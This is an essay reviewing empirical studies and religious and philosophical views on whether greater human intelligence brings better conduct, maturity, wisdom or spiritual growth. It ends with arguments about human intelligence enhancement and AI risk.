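Apparent good conduct can have several explanations. Suppose a clever shop assistant has a clean record after ten years at the till. She may have better morals and think that stealing from her employer is wrong. She may have better foresight of her own interests and see that a few banknotes aren't worth a lost job. She may have better circumstances, with pay good enough that she has never felt tempted. Or she may steal every week and alter the receipts so well that nobody has noticed. Only the first explanation is moral improvement.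 The second and third would still make her safe to employ, so they support a prediction about behaviour but not about moral growth.

### Crime

The largest studies come from Nordic countries, where the army used to test nearly every young man and the state records every conviction. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) covers 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. It compares each man's score on the army's test at about 18 with his convictions up to 2009 for violent crimes such as assault, robbery and threats. Among the full brothers in the sample, men with a violent conviction scored 0.72 standard deviations, or about 11 IQ points, lower than the rest. The conviction rate fell with each step up the scale. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz,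 Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar, mostly straight-line pattern among Finnish men born in 1987.

Childhood poverty could both lower test scores and lead to crime. In the Swedish researchers' model, each extra point on the army's nine-point scale shifted a man's risk by −0.19 along a bell curve. The shift only shrank to −0.18 when they accounted for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town. Poverty may also matter less than people assume. *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study* cites an early meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) that found only a modest link between social class and crime (−0.09).

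Income and town size are poor measures of how parents treat their children, so Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers. The shift shrank to −0.10 between full brothers. Suppose a man has a 6% chance of a violent conviction. A man who scored one standard deviation higher would have a chance of just under 3% according to the figure for the whole population, or about 4% according to the figure for brothers.

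Part of this fall comes from random error in the tests, which makes up a larger share of the small differences between brothers than of the differences between strangers. Frisell and colleagues calculated that error alone would have reduced the figure to between −0.14 and −0.17. Something brothers share, perhaps their parents' behaviour, probably accounts for the rest of the fall, but most of the link between intelligence and violence remained.

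Genes could explain some of what remained. Full brothers share only about half of the genetic variants that differ between people, so the brother with the higher score may also have inherited a calmer temperament. A Swedish study of more than a million men makes it plausible that such traits are inherited together. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Sons' Intelligence Linked to Fathers' Criminal History*, sons of men with criminal records tend to have lower cognitive ability, and the link is explained by genes that father and son share rather than by the father's behaviour.

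Conviction records also leave out offenders who escape conviction. Frisell and colleagues think less intelligent offenders are probably easier to identify and fare worse under interrogation. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth*, a five-year study of young offenders, found that those with higher IQs were rearrested less often, which could mean that they took fewer risks or were better at avoiding arrest.

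Escaping arrest is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* describes a review in which delinquents had lower IQs whether researchers used official records or asked people what they had done. In 1988 Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva compared young New Zealanders whose offences the police knew about with others who had only admitted theirs to researchers. The two groups had similar IQs, and both scored lower than people who reported little offending. But when the criminologist James Oleson questioned 465 people with an average IQ of about 149, they reported somewhat more offending than his 756 controls. However, he recruited many of the 465 through a high-IQ society, whose members may be unusual in other ways.

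This evidence doesn't separate the effect of morals from that of foresight. Assault rarely benefits the person who commits it, so a selfish man who thinks ahead and a kind man will both usually avoid it. Profitable, low-risk crimes would be a better test, but official records of them are the least reliable.

### Cooperation in repeated games

Laboratory experiments can separate these explanations more clearly. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, recruited 792 people, mostly students at a British university, for several games. The main one was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player's points depend on both choices:

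| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. But after each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, who could retaliate.

The researchers gave the students a puzzle test, then put the higher scorers in one session and the lower scorers in another without telling them why. The groups cooperated about equally often at first. As they gained experience with a series of partners, the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate 80 to 90% of the time, while the lower-scoring groups stayed at about 40%.

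A player who cares only about her own points would do the same, so this behavior need not reflect moral superiority. If her partner is cooperating, she can gain 2 points by defecting. But if the partner then defects for the rest of the game, she will get 25 points a round instead of 48, a loss of 23. A 75% chance of continuing means she can expect three more rounds (0.75 ÷ 0.25), so she would lose 69 points to gain 2.

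Her main risk is in the first round, where she loses 13 points (25 − 12) if she cooperates with someone who always defects. Let p be the chance that a new partner will cooperate until she defects. Compared with always defecting, cooperating gains her 67 points (69 − 2) with such a partner and loses her 13 otherwise. Cooperating is better on average when 67p is greater than 13(1 − p), so p has to be above 16%. If the chance of another round is only 50%, she can expect just one more, and p has to be above 38%.

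The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. Both groups cooperated little when the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50%, except in one unusual session. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. The lower-scoring students were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, giving up a profitable arrangement for an immediate gain of 2 points. In two other games, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, both groups kept to their agreements about equally well. Proto and colleagues suggest that the lower scorers more often failed to keep their own plan in mind.

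Circumstances and concealment are unlikely to explain the gap, because everyone played for the same stakes and partners could see each other's choices after every round. The remaining explanations, prudence and accuracy, are enough to produce the result without any difference in kindness. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, also increased cooperation, but only for a while. Outside the laboratory, a plumber might do careful work for people on his street only because he wants them to call him again, and perhaps do bad work for a tourist.

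In a second experiment, reported in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) had 214 people in Heidelberg play the same game, either with others of similar ability or in mixed groups. Lower scorers learned to cooperate when they played with higher scorers. In the first half of the session, cooperation was about 22 percentage points lower in the separate low-scoring groups than in the mixed ones. Higher scorers earned less in mixed groups than among themselves, and they were less willing to resume cooperation after a partner had defected. Harsher play is a sensible response to partners who make more mistakes, but it also punishes those who defected by accident.

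More intelligent players can also become warier when they know how intelligent their partners are. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation fell because the more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. In another game, where players must agree on whose preferred outcome to choose, some of the more intelligent players tried to force their own. Players of the same intelligence behaved differently because the information changed what was prudent or profitable.

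### Giving and honesty

Foresight doesn't seem to be the only explanation, because clever people are not always selfish towards strangers they will never deal with again. Stephen Burks and colleagues tested this with about a thousand trainee truck drivers in the United States. One driver could send money to an anonymous partner, who then decided how much to send back, and the game ended there. Drivers with higher IQs sent more. When responding, they also returned more than other drivers did to partners who had sent them money, and less to partners who hadn't.

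A selfish driver might send money because he expects a profit, so foresight could still explain the first result. But a driver who sends money back gets no later reward for it, so the second result is some evidence that more intelligent people care more about fairness, or at least follow its rules more closely. The more intelligent drivers were also harder on partners who gave nothing, so this is not evidence of unconditional generosity.

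Evidence about pure giving is weaker. In 2018 Armin Falk and colleagues published a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. People who rated their own mathematical skills more highly also tended to describe themselves as more altruistic, but people who overrate their maths may also overrate their generosity. Real donations also depend on income, which tends to rise with IQ, so a professor who gives $500 may be giving up less than a cleaner who gives $20.

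The best experiment on honesty comes from Israel, where Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol asked 427 soldiers to roll a die in private and report the result. Each point they reported earned them half an hour of extra leave. Nobody could prove that a particular soldier had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher group average reveals lying. Soldiers who scored higher on the army's entrance tests were more honest on average. Ruffle and Tobol found the same pattern among 156 civilians who rolled for cash.

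Fear of punishment can't easily explain this result, so it may be the most encouraging one in this area. Circumstances could still matter. Soldiers with high scores may get more interesting jobs and be less desperate to leave the base, and better-paid civilians may care less about a few coins. Money affects how honest people look. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop put envelopes visibly containing cash through the wrong letterboxes in a Dutch city. Rich households returned them much more often than poor ones, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for the financial pressure on poor households.

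In a 2015 meta-analysis, Delroy Paulhus and Patrick Dubois found that students with higher cognitive ability cheat less at school. They also have less to gain from cheating, since a student who already knows the answers has no reason to copy them. Psychologists also measure honesty as a personality trait, called honesty-humility, by asking people whether they would flatter, cheat or exploit others. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) reports that this trait is unrelated to cognitive ability.

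### Social attitudes

*Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) studied 7,070 British people born in 1970 and found that those with higher intelligence scores at 10 held more liberal attitudes at 30. The researchers describe the link as strong. Education accounted for part of it, but the social class of people's jobs did not. *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment* (Schoon and colleagues, 2010) examined the same link in 8,804 people born in 1958. Both studies treated opposition to racism, social liberalism and support for gender equality as parts of one attitude.

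The title of the 1970 study describes these attitudes as enlightened, but brighter children also grew up to hold more conservative economic views, which many liberals would not praise. *Does intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism?* examined two British groups of more than 7,100 people each. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intelligence in childhood were, on average, 0.20 standard deviations more conservative on economic questions as adults in one group and 0.26 in the other.

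Self-interest could explain both findings. Intelligent people tend to earn more, so low taxes suit them, and they compete less with immigrants for low-paid work, so they have little to lose from tolerance. A moral explanation is also possible, because understanding another group's position takes thought and might lead to sympathy. Intelligent people may also be better at knowing which answers will sound bad to an interviewer, just as intelligent offenders may be better at avoiding being caught.

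Geoffrey Wodtke's *Are Smart People Less Racist?* (2016) gives some reason to suspect this. In a large American survey, white people with better vocabularies expressed less prejudice against black people and more support for racial equality in principle. But they were no more likely to support various policies to reduce racial inequality. Some may have had principled objections to those policies. Wodtke also found that the links between vocabulary and tolerance had emerged slowly, as one would expect if clever people had learned what educated society now finds respectable.

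### Dark traits

Psychologists use the term "dark triad" for three traits that involve disregard for other people: psychopathy, Machiavellianism (cold, calculating manipulation) and narcissism (a sense of superiority). As intelligence rises, all three should become less common if greater intelligence made people kinder, or more common if the evil genius of fiction were typical.

Neither happens to any great extent. Michels combined the results of 143 studies:

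| Trait | People | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 34,253 | −0.075 |
| Machiavellianism | 1,901 | 0.024 |
| Narcissism | 2,634 | 0.025 |

The last two correlations are too small to distinguish from zero. A correlation of −0.075 is so weak that the more intelligent of two people picked at random would have the lower psychopathy score only about 52% of the time.

This small link comes from the impulsive and criminal parts of psychopathy. Superficial charm, grandiosity and manipulating others seem to be unrelated to intelligence. Intelligent people may therefore be a little less reckless, but this evidence doesn't suggest that they use or deceive others less. Many researchers also count a person's criminal record towards their psychopathy score, so a clever psychopath who avoids arrest could score too low.

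The true link could be larger, because many of the studies looked only at prisoners, who differ from each other less than people in general do, and this tends to make correlations look weaker. When Michels pooled the original data from seven studies, covering 966 people, the correlation was −0.32. He trusts the larger analysis more, since the seven data sets may not be typical. A study by Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological tests, found that people with higher IQs scored lower on narcissism and sadism but not on Machiavellianism.

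Averages like these also hide how intelligence affects people who are already manipulative. In the study of young offenders, psychopathic traits and IQ together predicted rearrest in a way that neither did alone. An old theory mentioned in the study holds that people who are both clever and conniving become more deeply involved in antisocial behaviour. A few such people could do a lot of damage without changing the correlation across the whole population.

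### Why a difference between people is not the effect of a change

All these findings come from comparing people who have always differed. Suppose Erik scores 115 and has no criminal record, while his brother Johan scores 100 and has a conviction for assault. Johan may also be more impulsive, and his friends may drink more. His behaviour could also have lowered his score, because boys who skip school learn less and may not try hard on an army test. Raising Johan's score to 115 would make him as good as Erik at solving puzzles, but it wouldn't necessarily change his temper or his friends.

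Whether shared causes distort the forecast depends on the method of enhancement. If some genetic variants raise IQ and also make people calmer, a drug that raised IQ would not make its users calmer, but parents who chose an embryo with those variants might get both effects. A researcher using today's link between IQ and conduct to predict the drug's effects would therefore have to subtract the variants' calming effect, which should stay in a forecast for embryo selection.

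Some advantages of intelligence also depend on being more intelligent than other people. A higher score may keep Johan out of trouble by helping him get a better job. If everyone else's score rose too, he might be no more likely to get that job.

The ideal study would raise the intelligence of randomly chosen people and then track their behavior. Nobody has done this with strong enhancement, but governments have changed children's schooling and reduced their exposure to lead, and both changes affected IQ.

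### Extra schooling

In a 2018 meta-analysis of data on more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob concluded that a year of schooling raises IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points. The estimate was 1.2 points in studies that compared people who had similar scores before their schooling diverged, 2.1 in studies of laws that kept children in school for longer, and 5.2 in comparisons of children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. The laws are especially useful evidence because they also affected children who would rather have left. Some of the gain may be in particular skills that tests measure and not in general ability, as Ritchie and two other colleagues found in an earlier study of elderly Scots.

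Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti used similar laws to study crime in the United States. Because states raised the school leaving age at different times, Lochner and Moretti could compare men who grew up under different rules. They found in 2004 that an extra year of schooling lowered the chance of being in prison by about 0.1 percentage points for white men and 0.4 points for black men. When average schooling in a state rose by a year, arrests fell by about 11%. Self-reported crime showed a similar pattern, so the educated were not merely better at avoiding the police. In Sweden, Randi Hjalmarsson, Helena Holmlund and Matthew Lindquist studied a reform that lengthened compulsory schooling. Each extra year lowered men's chance of a conviction by 6.7%.

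These are strong findings about schooling, but schools do more than raise IQ. Teachers tell children not to hit each other and make them wait their turn. A teenager in a classroom has less time to steal cars, and a diploma helps him find work he would not want to lose. Lochner and Moretti think much of the benefit comes through higher wages, which is a matter of circumstances and self-interest.

The Swedish figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of schooling's effect on crime could come from IQ. If intelligence explains the whole difference between brothers, and a year of school adds 2 IQ points, then an extra year would lower a man's chance of a violent conviction from 6% to about 5.7%, a relative fall of roughly 5%. That is close to the Swedish estimate for schooling and about half the American one, although those estimates also cover other crimes. IQ could therefore account for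 a good deal of the effect, but the calculation assumes the largest effect of IQ that the comparison of brothers allows.

Two American preschool experiments come closest to a trial of enhancement, because researchers assigned poor children to the programmes at random. The Perry Preschool in Michigan raised children's IQs at first, but the gain had mostly disappeared by about the age of eight. The children still grew up to commit fewer crimes. By the age of 40, 36% of them had five or more arrests, compared with 55% of the control group. James Heckman and colleagues attribute much of this difference to better behaviour in childhood. In the Abecedarian Project in North Carolina, participants' IQs were still about 4 points higher than the control group's at 21, but an early follow-up found no clear difference in crime. Each experiment had fewer than 130 children, so chance could explain part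 of the contrast between their results.

### Removing lead

Children take in lead from old paint and water pipes, and they also took it in from car exhaust until governments banned leaded petrol. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children. Those with 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about 4 IQ points lower than those with 2.4, after the researchers accounted for differences such as the mother's IQ. Cleaning up lead is therefore a kind of intelligence enhancement that many countries have already carried out.

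Reducing children's exposure to lead also seems to improve their behaviour. Anna Aizer and Janet Currie linked blood tests to school and court records for about 120,000 children in Rhode Island. They estimated that each extra microgram of lead per decilitre of blood raised a child's chance of suspension from school by 6 to 9%, and a boy's chance of juvenile detention by 27 to 74%. The size of the effect on detention is therefore quite uncertain.

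But lead damages self-control as well as intelligence. Hans Grönqvist, Peter Nilsson and Per-Olof Robling followed 800,000 Swedish children as the country phased out leaded petrol. They found that changes in traits other than cognitive ability, such as self-control and persistence, explained a sizeable part of lead's effect on crime. Moffitt and colleagues followed about a thousand New Zealanders from birth to the age of 32. They found that 43% of the fifth with the least self-control as children had a criminal conviction, compared with 13% of the fifth with the most. The link between self-control and crime held after the researchers accounted for IQ and social class.

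Claims that falling exposure to lead explains most of the recent drop in crime are probably too strong. Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro reviewed 24 studies in 2022 and found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish large effects than small ones. After correcting for this, they estimated that falling exposure accounts for 7 to 28% of the decline in American homicide. Nobody knows how much of that effect came from higher intelligence, so an enhancement that raised IQ but not self-control might bring much less of the benefit.

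### How causal each result looks

| Outcome | Size of the link or effect | Is intelligence the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Violent convictions | Shift in risk of −0.19 per point on the army's scale; −0.10 between full brothers | Probably in part; genes and detection may explain some of it |
| Cooperation in long repeated games | 80–90% in higher-scoring groups, about 40% in lower-scoring ones | Plausibly, through prudence and fewer mistakes |
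| Giving to strangers | Positive in some studies; no reliable overall figure | Unclear |
| Honesty about private die rolls | More honest at higher scores; 427 soldiers and 156 civilians | Unclear; circumstances may differ |
| Honesty as a personality trait | About zero | No link to explain |
| Socially liberal attitudes | Strong link among 7,070 Britons | Partly through education; may reflect social surroundings |
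| Economic conservatism | 0.20 and 0.26 | Unclear; self-interest is a possible reason |
| Psychopathy | −0.075 | Weak link, mainly with impulsive and criminal behaviour |
| Machiavellianism and narcissism | About 0.02 each | No clear link to explain |
| An extra year of school | 1 to 5 more IQ points; 6.7% lower chance of conviction for Swedish men | Schooling reduces crime; the part due to IQ is unknown |
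| Less lead in childhood | About 4 more IQ points for a fall from 10 to 2.4 micrograms; less crime, by a disputed amount | Lead probably matters; self-control explains part of the effect |

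## Whether intelligence brings wisdom or spiritual growth

People who hope that enhancement will bring spiritual growth expect it to do more than reduce crime. A person can obey every law and return every lost wallet without loving anybody. Whether greater intelligence would help that person grow spiritually depends on what spiritual growth is, and religious traditions differ on that.

### Christian love and Buddhist insight

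For Christians, spiritual growth mainly means coming to love God and other people more. Jesus calls these the two greatest commandments. When a lawyer asks him who counts as a neighbour, he tells of a priest and a Levite, who both know the religious law well but walk past a wounded man. A Samaritan, from a people Jesus's listeners despised, stops to help. Paul writes to the Corinthians that someone who understood all mysteries but had no love would be nothing. Christians generally believe that this love begins with God's grace, so nobody can produce it by technique alone.

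Buddhism looks more promising for the prediction, because Buddhists trace suffering to ignorance as well as craving. The ignorance is mistaking passing things for lasting ones and believing that one has a fixed, separate self. Many Buddhists say that insight into these mistakes must go with compassion, and compare the two to the wings of a bird. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, argued that this insight supports compassion, because if there is no lasting self, a person has no special reason to prevent her own pain and ignore everyone else's.

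A clever person might follow that argument sooner than others, but following it is not yet insight. Buddhists distinguish three kinds of understanding, which come from hearing a teaching, thinking it over and meditating, and they regard the third as the kind that frees people. In one traditional story, the monk Cūḷapanthaka fails to memorise a single verse in four months. The Buddha gives him a clean cloth to rub, and he reaches enlightenment as he watches it grow dirty. Ānanda, who remembered more of the Buddha's teaching than anyone else, was still unenlightened when the Buddha died. These stories show that Buddhists don't mean by insight what psychologists mean by intelligence, though they aren't evidence about how often slow learners succeed.

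Christians and Buddhists disagree about God and the soul, but neither tradition reserves its highest attainments for clever people.

### Peters and the transhumanists

Ted Peters's claim that intelligence has no built-in moral compass comes from the Christian account. He argues mainly against transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. In *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* (2019), he calls their movement a disguised religion that assumes enhanced intelligence can redeem people.

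In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?*, Peters counts self-reflection, understanding other minds and sound judgement as marks of intelligence, so his criticism goes beyond the narrowness of IQ tests. Someone could have all of these abilities and use them to win an election at the expense of the people who voted for him. Peters thinks love is what turns people towards God, their neighbours and the common good, so enhanced intelligence would count as spiritual progress only if love directed it.

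A Christian could answer him by citing Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, who held that people can't love what they don't know at all. Suppose a woman thinks her neighbour is lazy, then learns that he has a heart condition. She can now love him more easily, and she knows how to help. Greater intelligence might lead to many more discoveries like this. But Aquinas added that people can love something perfectly without knowing it perfectly, so a little knowledge may be enough. He also warned that learning can make people rely on themselves and become less devout, although he thought it deepened the devotion of those who submitted it to God.

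The best transhumanist reply doesn't depend on intelligence giving people moral direction. Peters quotes Nick Bostrom's description of future people who understand their own minds completely and can put themselves into any inner state they choose. Such people could decide to become more loving, and their intelligence would help them find out how. Harriet, who wants her colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't, could get rid of her spite. However, a man proud of being ruthless could use the same powers to remove his remaining scruples.

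Peters could accept much of this reply, since he writes in *Technological Salvation?* that intelligence amplification can be a tool for Christian ministry. He and Bostrom would still disagree about where the love would come from. Bostrom's future people would have to choose it, and they would do so only if they already wanted it, whereas Peters thinks it starts with God.

### Growth in stages

Three American researchers tried to describe growth in a way that people of any religion could accept. All three drew on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who found that children reason first about things in front of them and later about abstract possibilities.

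| | Early stages | Middle stages | Late stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Kohlberg, moral reasoning | Avoid punishment, trade favours | Win approval, uphold the law | Judge laws by general principles |
| Jane Loevinger, ego development | Act on impulse, look after oneself | Fit in with the group, then set one's own standards | Respect other people's independence, live with inner conflict |
| James Fowler, faith | Take religious stories literally | Share the beliefs of one's community | Examine those beliefs, learn from other traditions, live for all humanity |

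Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas, the best known of which is whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford to save his wife. He scored people's reasons rather than their verdicts, so "he'll go to jail" gets a low score and an appeal to the value of life can get a high one. Loevinger used "ego" to mean the frame of reference through which a person sees the social world. Fowler used "faith" to mean the way people find meaning, so atheists can have it too. He interviewed 359 people and placed only one at his highest stage. His examples of that stage included Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

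Kohlberg and Fowler held that cognitive development is necessary but not sufficient for reaching the later stages of their theories, and other psychologists have said the same about Loevinger's stages. A child who can't yet imagine how a law would affect strangers can't judge it by general principles, but an adult who can imagine this may still think only of himself.

In 1980, Lawrence Walker studied how logic and perspective-taking relate to moral reasoning in Canadian schoolchildren. Many children who had mastered the relevant tasks in both still reasoned at a lower moral stage, but hardly any had reached the higher stage without mastering them. When Walker had children role-play arguments from the next stage up, only those who already had both abilities advanced.

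If intelligence works like this, it makes reasoning at the highest stage possible but doesn't make people want to do it. A gain of 30 IQ points would then matter most to people whose limited intelligence now prevents such reasoning, and might do nothing for those who could already reason this way but don't.

### Whose values count as higher

Calling one stage of moral development higher than another is a value judgement. Kohlberg based his stages on a study of American boys. His former colleague Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that the scoring ranked abstract justice above care for particular people, and so gave many women lower scores. Walker later reviewed the evidence and found few differences between men's and women's scores, but that finding doesn't settle whether justice should rank above care.

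In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found reasoning from general principles in most city populations but not in traditional villages. Perhaps villagers hadn't developed as far, or perhaps their best reasoning, which often appealed to duties within a community, didn't fit Kohlberg's scheme.

In 1983, Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone gave Scottish students the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire based on Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Left-wing students scored higher than right-wing ones, but the right-wing students' scores rose sharply when they were asked to answer as a left-wing radical would. Answering in this role hadn't made them more morally mature, so the original gap was probably due in part to political opinion. A high score is therefore weak evidence of moral growth, especially since more intelligent people tend to hold socially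 liberal opinions.

Fowler's critics have similarly complained that his later stages resemble liberal Protestantism. A woman who reads scripture literally and nurses the sick every day could score below a theology student who has examined all his beliefs and helps nobody. She might also think that moving to a "higher" stage would mean losing her faith.

### Intelligence and maturity

The best evidence on how intelligence relates to maturity comes from studies of Loevinger's stages. In her test, people complete 36 unfinished sentences, and trained raters assign each answer to a stage. For "Raising a family...", they rate "takes planning" higher than "is nice if you can afford children". Some psychologists suspected that such tests only measured intelligence. Cohn and Westenberg checked this in *Intelligence and Maturity* (2004) by pooling 42 studies with 5,648 participants.

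The average correlation between intelligence and ego level, the kind of maturity Loevinger's test measures, was 0.30, ranging from 0.20 to 0.34 depending on the kind of ability tested. Leading intelligence tests for children typically correlate about 0.72 with each other, so Loevinger's test must also measure something other than intelligence. With a correlation of 0.30, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would also be the more mature about 60% of the time. If intelligence caused the whole link, a gain of 30 IQ points (two standard deviations) would raise maturity by 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large change. However, education and a stable home could raise both intelligence and maturity, in which case enhancement would have a smaller effect.

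The correlation was also stronger in less mature groups. It was 0.45 in groups whose average was at or below the conformist stage, where people mainly want to fit in, and 0.24 in groups above it. We would expect this if people need some intelligence to leave the early stages but gain less from it afterwards. On the same generous assumption about causes, 30 IQ points would bring a gain of 0.9 standard deviations in the less mature groups and about 0.5 in the more mature ones. But Cohn and Westenberg looked for this pattern only after collecting the data, and it rests on 15 groups in all.

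Maturity predicted how people behaved even when researchers held intelligence constant. The relationship was significant in 29 of 31 such tests. Among teenage psychiatric patients, for example, ego level explained a further 13% of the variation in delinquency after the researchers accounted for intelligence and sex. If maturity does improve conduct, raising IQ is an indirect way to increase maturity. A parenting programme for poor mothers seems to have increased it more directly, since participants moved up in ego level without writing longer answers.

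Answer length correlated 0.54 with ego level, more strongly than intelligence did. Cohn and Westenberg reply that complex thoughts take more words to express, and that the scoring rules ignore length. The test also rewards a certain way of talking about oneself. People who say they are very like their mother, though they don't enjoy admitting it, get a higher rating than people who say they see her once a year because she lives in Florida. The raters learn how these people think about their mothers, but not whether they would look after them.

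Loevinger's suspicion may be better founded for Kohlberg's stages. In 1995 Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow found that gifted adolescents did unusually well on the Defining Issues Test, and that verbal ability accounted for most of their advantage. An enhancement that improved people's verbal ability might therefore raise their scores without improving their morals.

### Intelligence and wisdom

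Psychologists disagree about what wisdom is. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier remark in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (2023) that there have been almost as many definitions as research teams. In 2019 a group of researchers agreed on a common definition, which treats wisdom as a way of reasoning about problems that affect other people. By this definition, a wise person looks at a problem from several sides, knows the limits of her knowledge, and has moral aims, such as balancing her interests against other people's. Robert Sternberg's balance theory, which Judith Glück and Nic Weststrate quote in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (2022), also requires a wise person to have positive ethical values and seek a common good.

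As with Carter and Gordon's broad notion of wisdom, raising someone's IQ might not give them the values this definition requires. The definition also makes the studies harder to interpret, because most tests measure only part of it.

Some wisdom tests measure performance. In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which Paul Baltes and his colleagues developed, people think aloud about problems such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters judge how much each answer reflects knowledge of life, attention to context, tolerance of other people's values and awareness of uncertainty. Other tests use self-report, in which people say whether they agree with statements such as "I have overcome many painful events in my life".

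Dong and colleagues pooled the research on both kinds of test and found that, on either kind, wiser people tended to be more open to new experience and happier, and to have a stronger sense of personal growth. Intelligence was not among the traits linked to wisdom on both, so whether clever people look wiser depends on how researchers measure wisdom. Even on performance tests, which require people to reason about a hard problem on the spot, intelligence doesn't seem to be the main factor. Ursula Staudinger, David Lopez and Baltes found in 1997 that creativity and styles of thinking predicted scores on the Berlin test better than intelligence did.

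People's wisdom also varies with the situation in a way that IQ doesn't. In 2014 Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked people to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem than about their own. Their intelligence alone had not prevented this difference, but it disappeared, at least for a few minutes in a laboratory, when the researchers told them to think about their own problem from an outsider's point of view.

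### Intelligence and religiosity

In 2013, Miron Zuckerman, Jordan Silberman and Judith Hall combined 63 studies and found that more intelligent people tend to be less religious. A 2020 update covering 83 studies put the correlation at −0.20 to −0.23 among adults, which means that the more intelligent of two adults picked at random would be the less religious about 57% of the time. The link was stronger for religious belief than for behaviour such as going to church.

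Zuckerman and his colleagues suggest several explanations for why more intelligent people tend to be less religious. Intelligent people may be less willing to conform, or more inclined to check an intuitive answer. Intelligence may also give them some of what others get from religion, such as a sense of control over their lives. If refusing to conform is the main reason, intelligent people in an officially atheist country might be more drawn to religion than others are. Most of the studies come from Western, mainly Christian countries, so they provide little evidence on this.

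These results don't show that intelligence holds back spiritual growth, because typical surveys measure whether people believe in God, how often they pray and whether they attend services. Someone can do all of this and remain selfish, and the Letter of James points out that even demons believe in God. A Buddhist monk who denies that there is a creator could get a low score after thirty years of practising compassion.

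A Christian might answer that nobody can love God without believing in him, so losing belief is at least one kind of spiritual loss. An atheist could reply that giving up a false belief is a gain in insight. Which view is reasonable depends on whether God exists, and the correlation would be the same either way. To learn about spiritual growth, researchers would have to measure love or insight, and asking people how religious they are doesn't do that.

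### A child with an adult's strength

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt, supports enhancement but has set out the arguments on both sides. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists reasons why greater human intelligence might increase the risk that advanced AI kills everyone, though he warns that he doesn't believe all of them. One is that an enhancement aimed at IQ would make people more capable but not necessarily wiser. He compares this to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control, in which case it would do little harm.

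Enhancement could plausibly raise intelligence more than wisdom, because people can reliably raise a trait only if they can measure it, and IQ is much easier to measure than wisdom. *HIA and X-risk part 2* defines intelligence broadly enough to include wisdom and empathy, but concedes that in practice the word will mean IQ. Even the broad definition excludes self-control, kindness and conscientiousness.

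The comparison fits some methods better than others. An adult with a powerful brain implant might resemble the child, since he would gain new abilities in months but keep his old habits. A girl who developed from an edited embryo would have about twenty years to get used to her abilities, while parents and teachers corrected her. Her intelligence might also help her learn from her mistakes, whereas strong muscles don't help a child learn self-control.

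That last point fits tsvibt's argument that judgement, wisdom and even values depend on hard thinking. He sees no clear limit to how well people could do it. He also says that better values need groundwork. For example, a fisherman can't take the pain of fish into account until somebody has worked out whether fish feel pain. Helping a whole society towards better values is also hard, and he expects it to need more brainpower. He hopes, too, that smarter people would make society richer, which would give people more room to care about others.

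This is a good reason to expect intelligence to help, but not to expect it to be enough. *HIA and X-risk part 2* itself points out that better values may depend less on new ideas than on time and people's decisions. Someone may need years to bring their life into line with what they say they believe, and being able to solve puzzles faster wouldn't necessarily shorten that time.

### Whether strategic sense rises with IQ

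One reader of the essay doubted that intelligence brings strategic competence, meaning the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. He wrote that if his IQ is 145, about 11 million people are more intelligent than he is, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. He gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who is not. Ten years ago they might not have thought about the danger, but he no longer accepts that excuse. He concluded that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence, and that enhancement could create new problems faster than people learn to handle them.

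The figure of 11 million is probably too high. A reply pointed out that it assumes an average IQ of 100 worldwide, although test-makers set that average in rich, healthy countries. The reader then used AI systems to produce new estimates, from 1 million to 7.5 million. His argument works about as well with any of these numbers.

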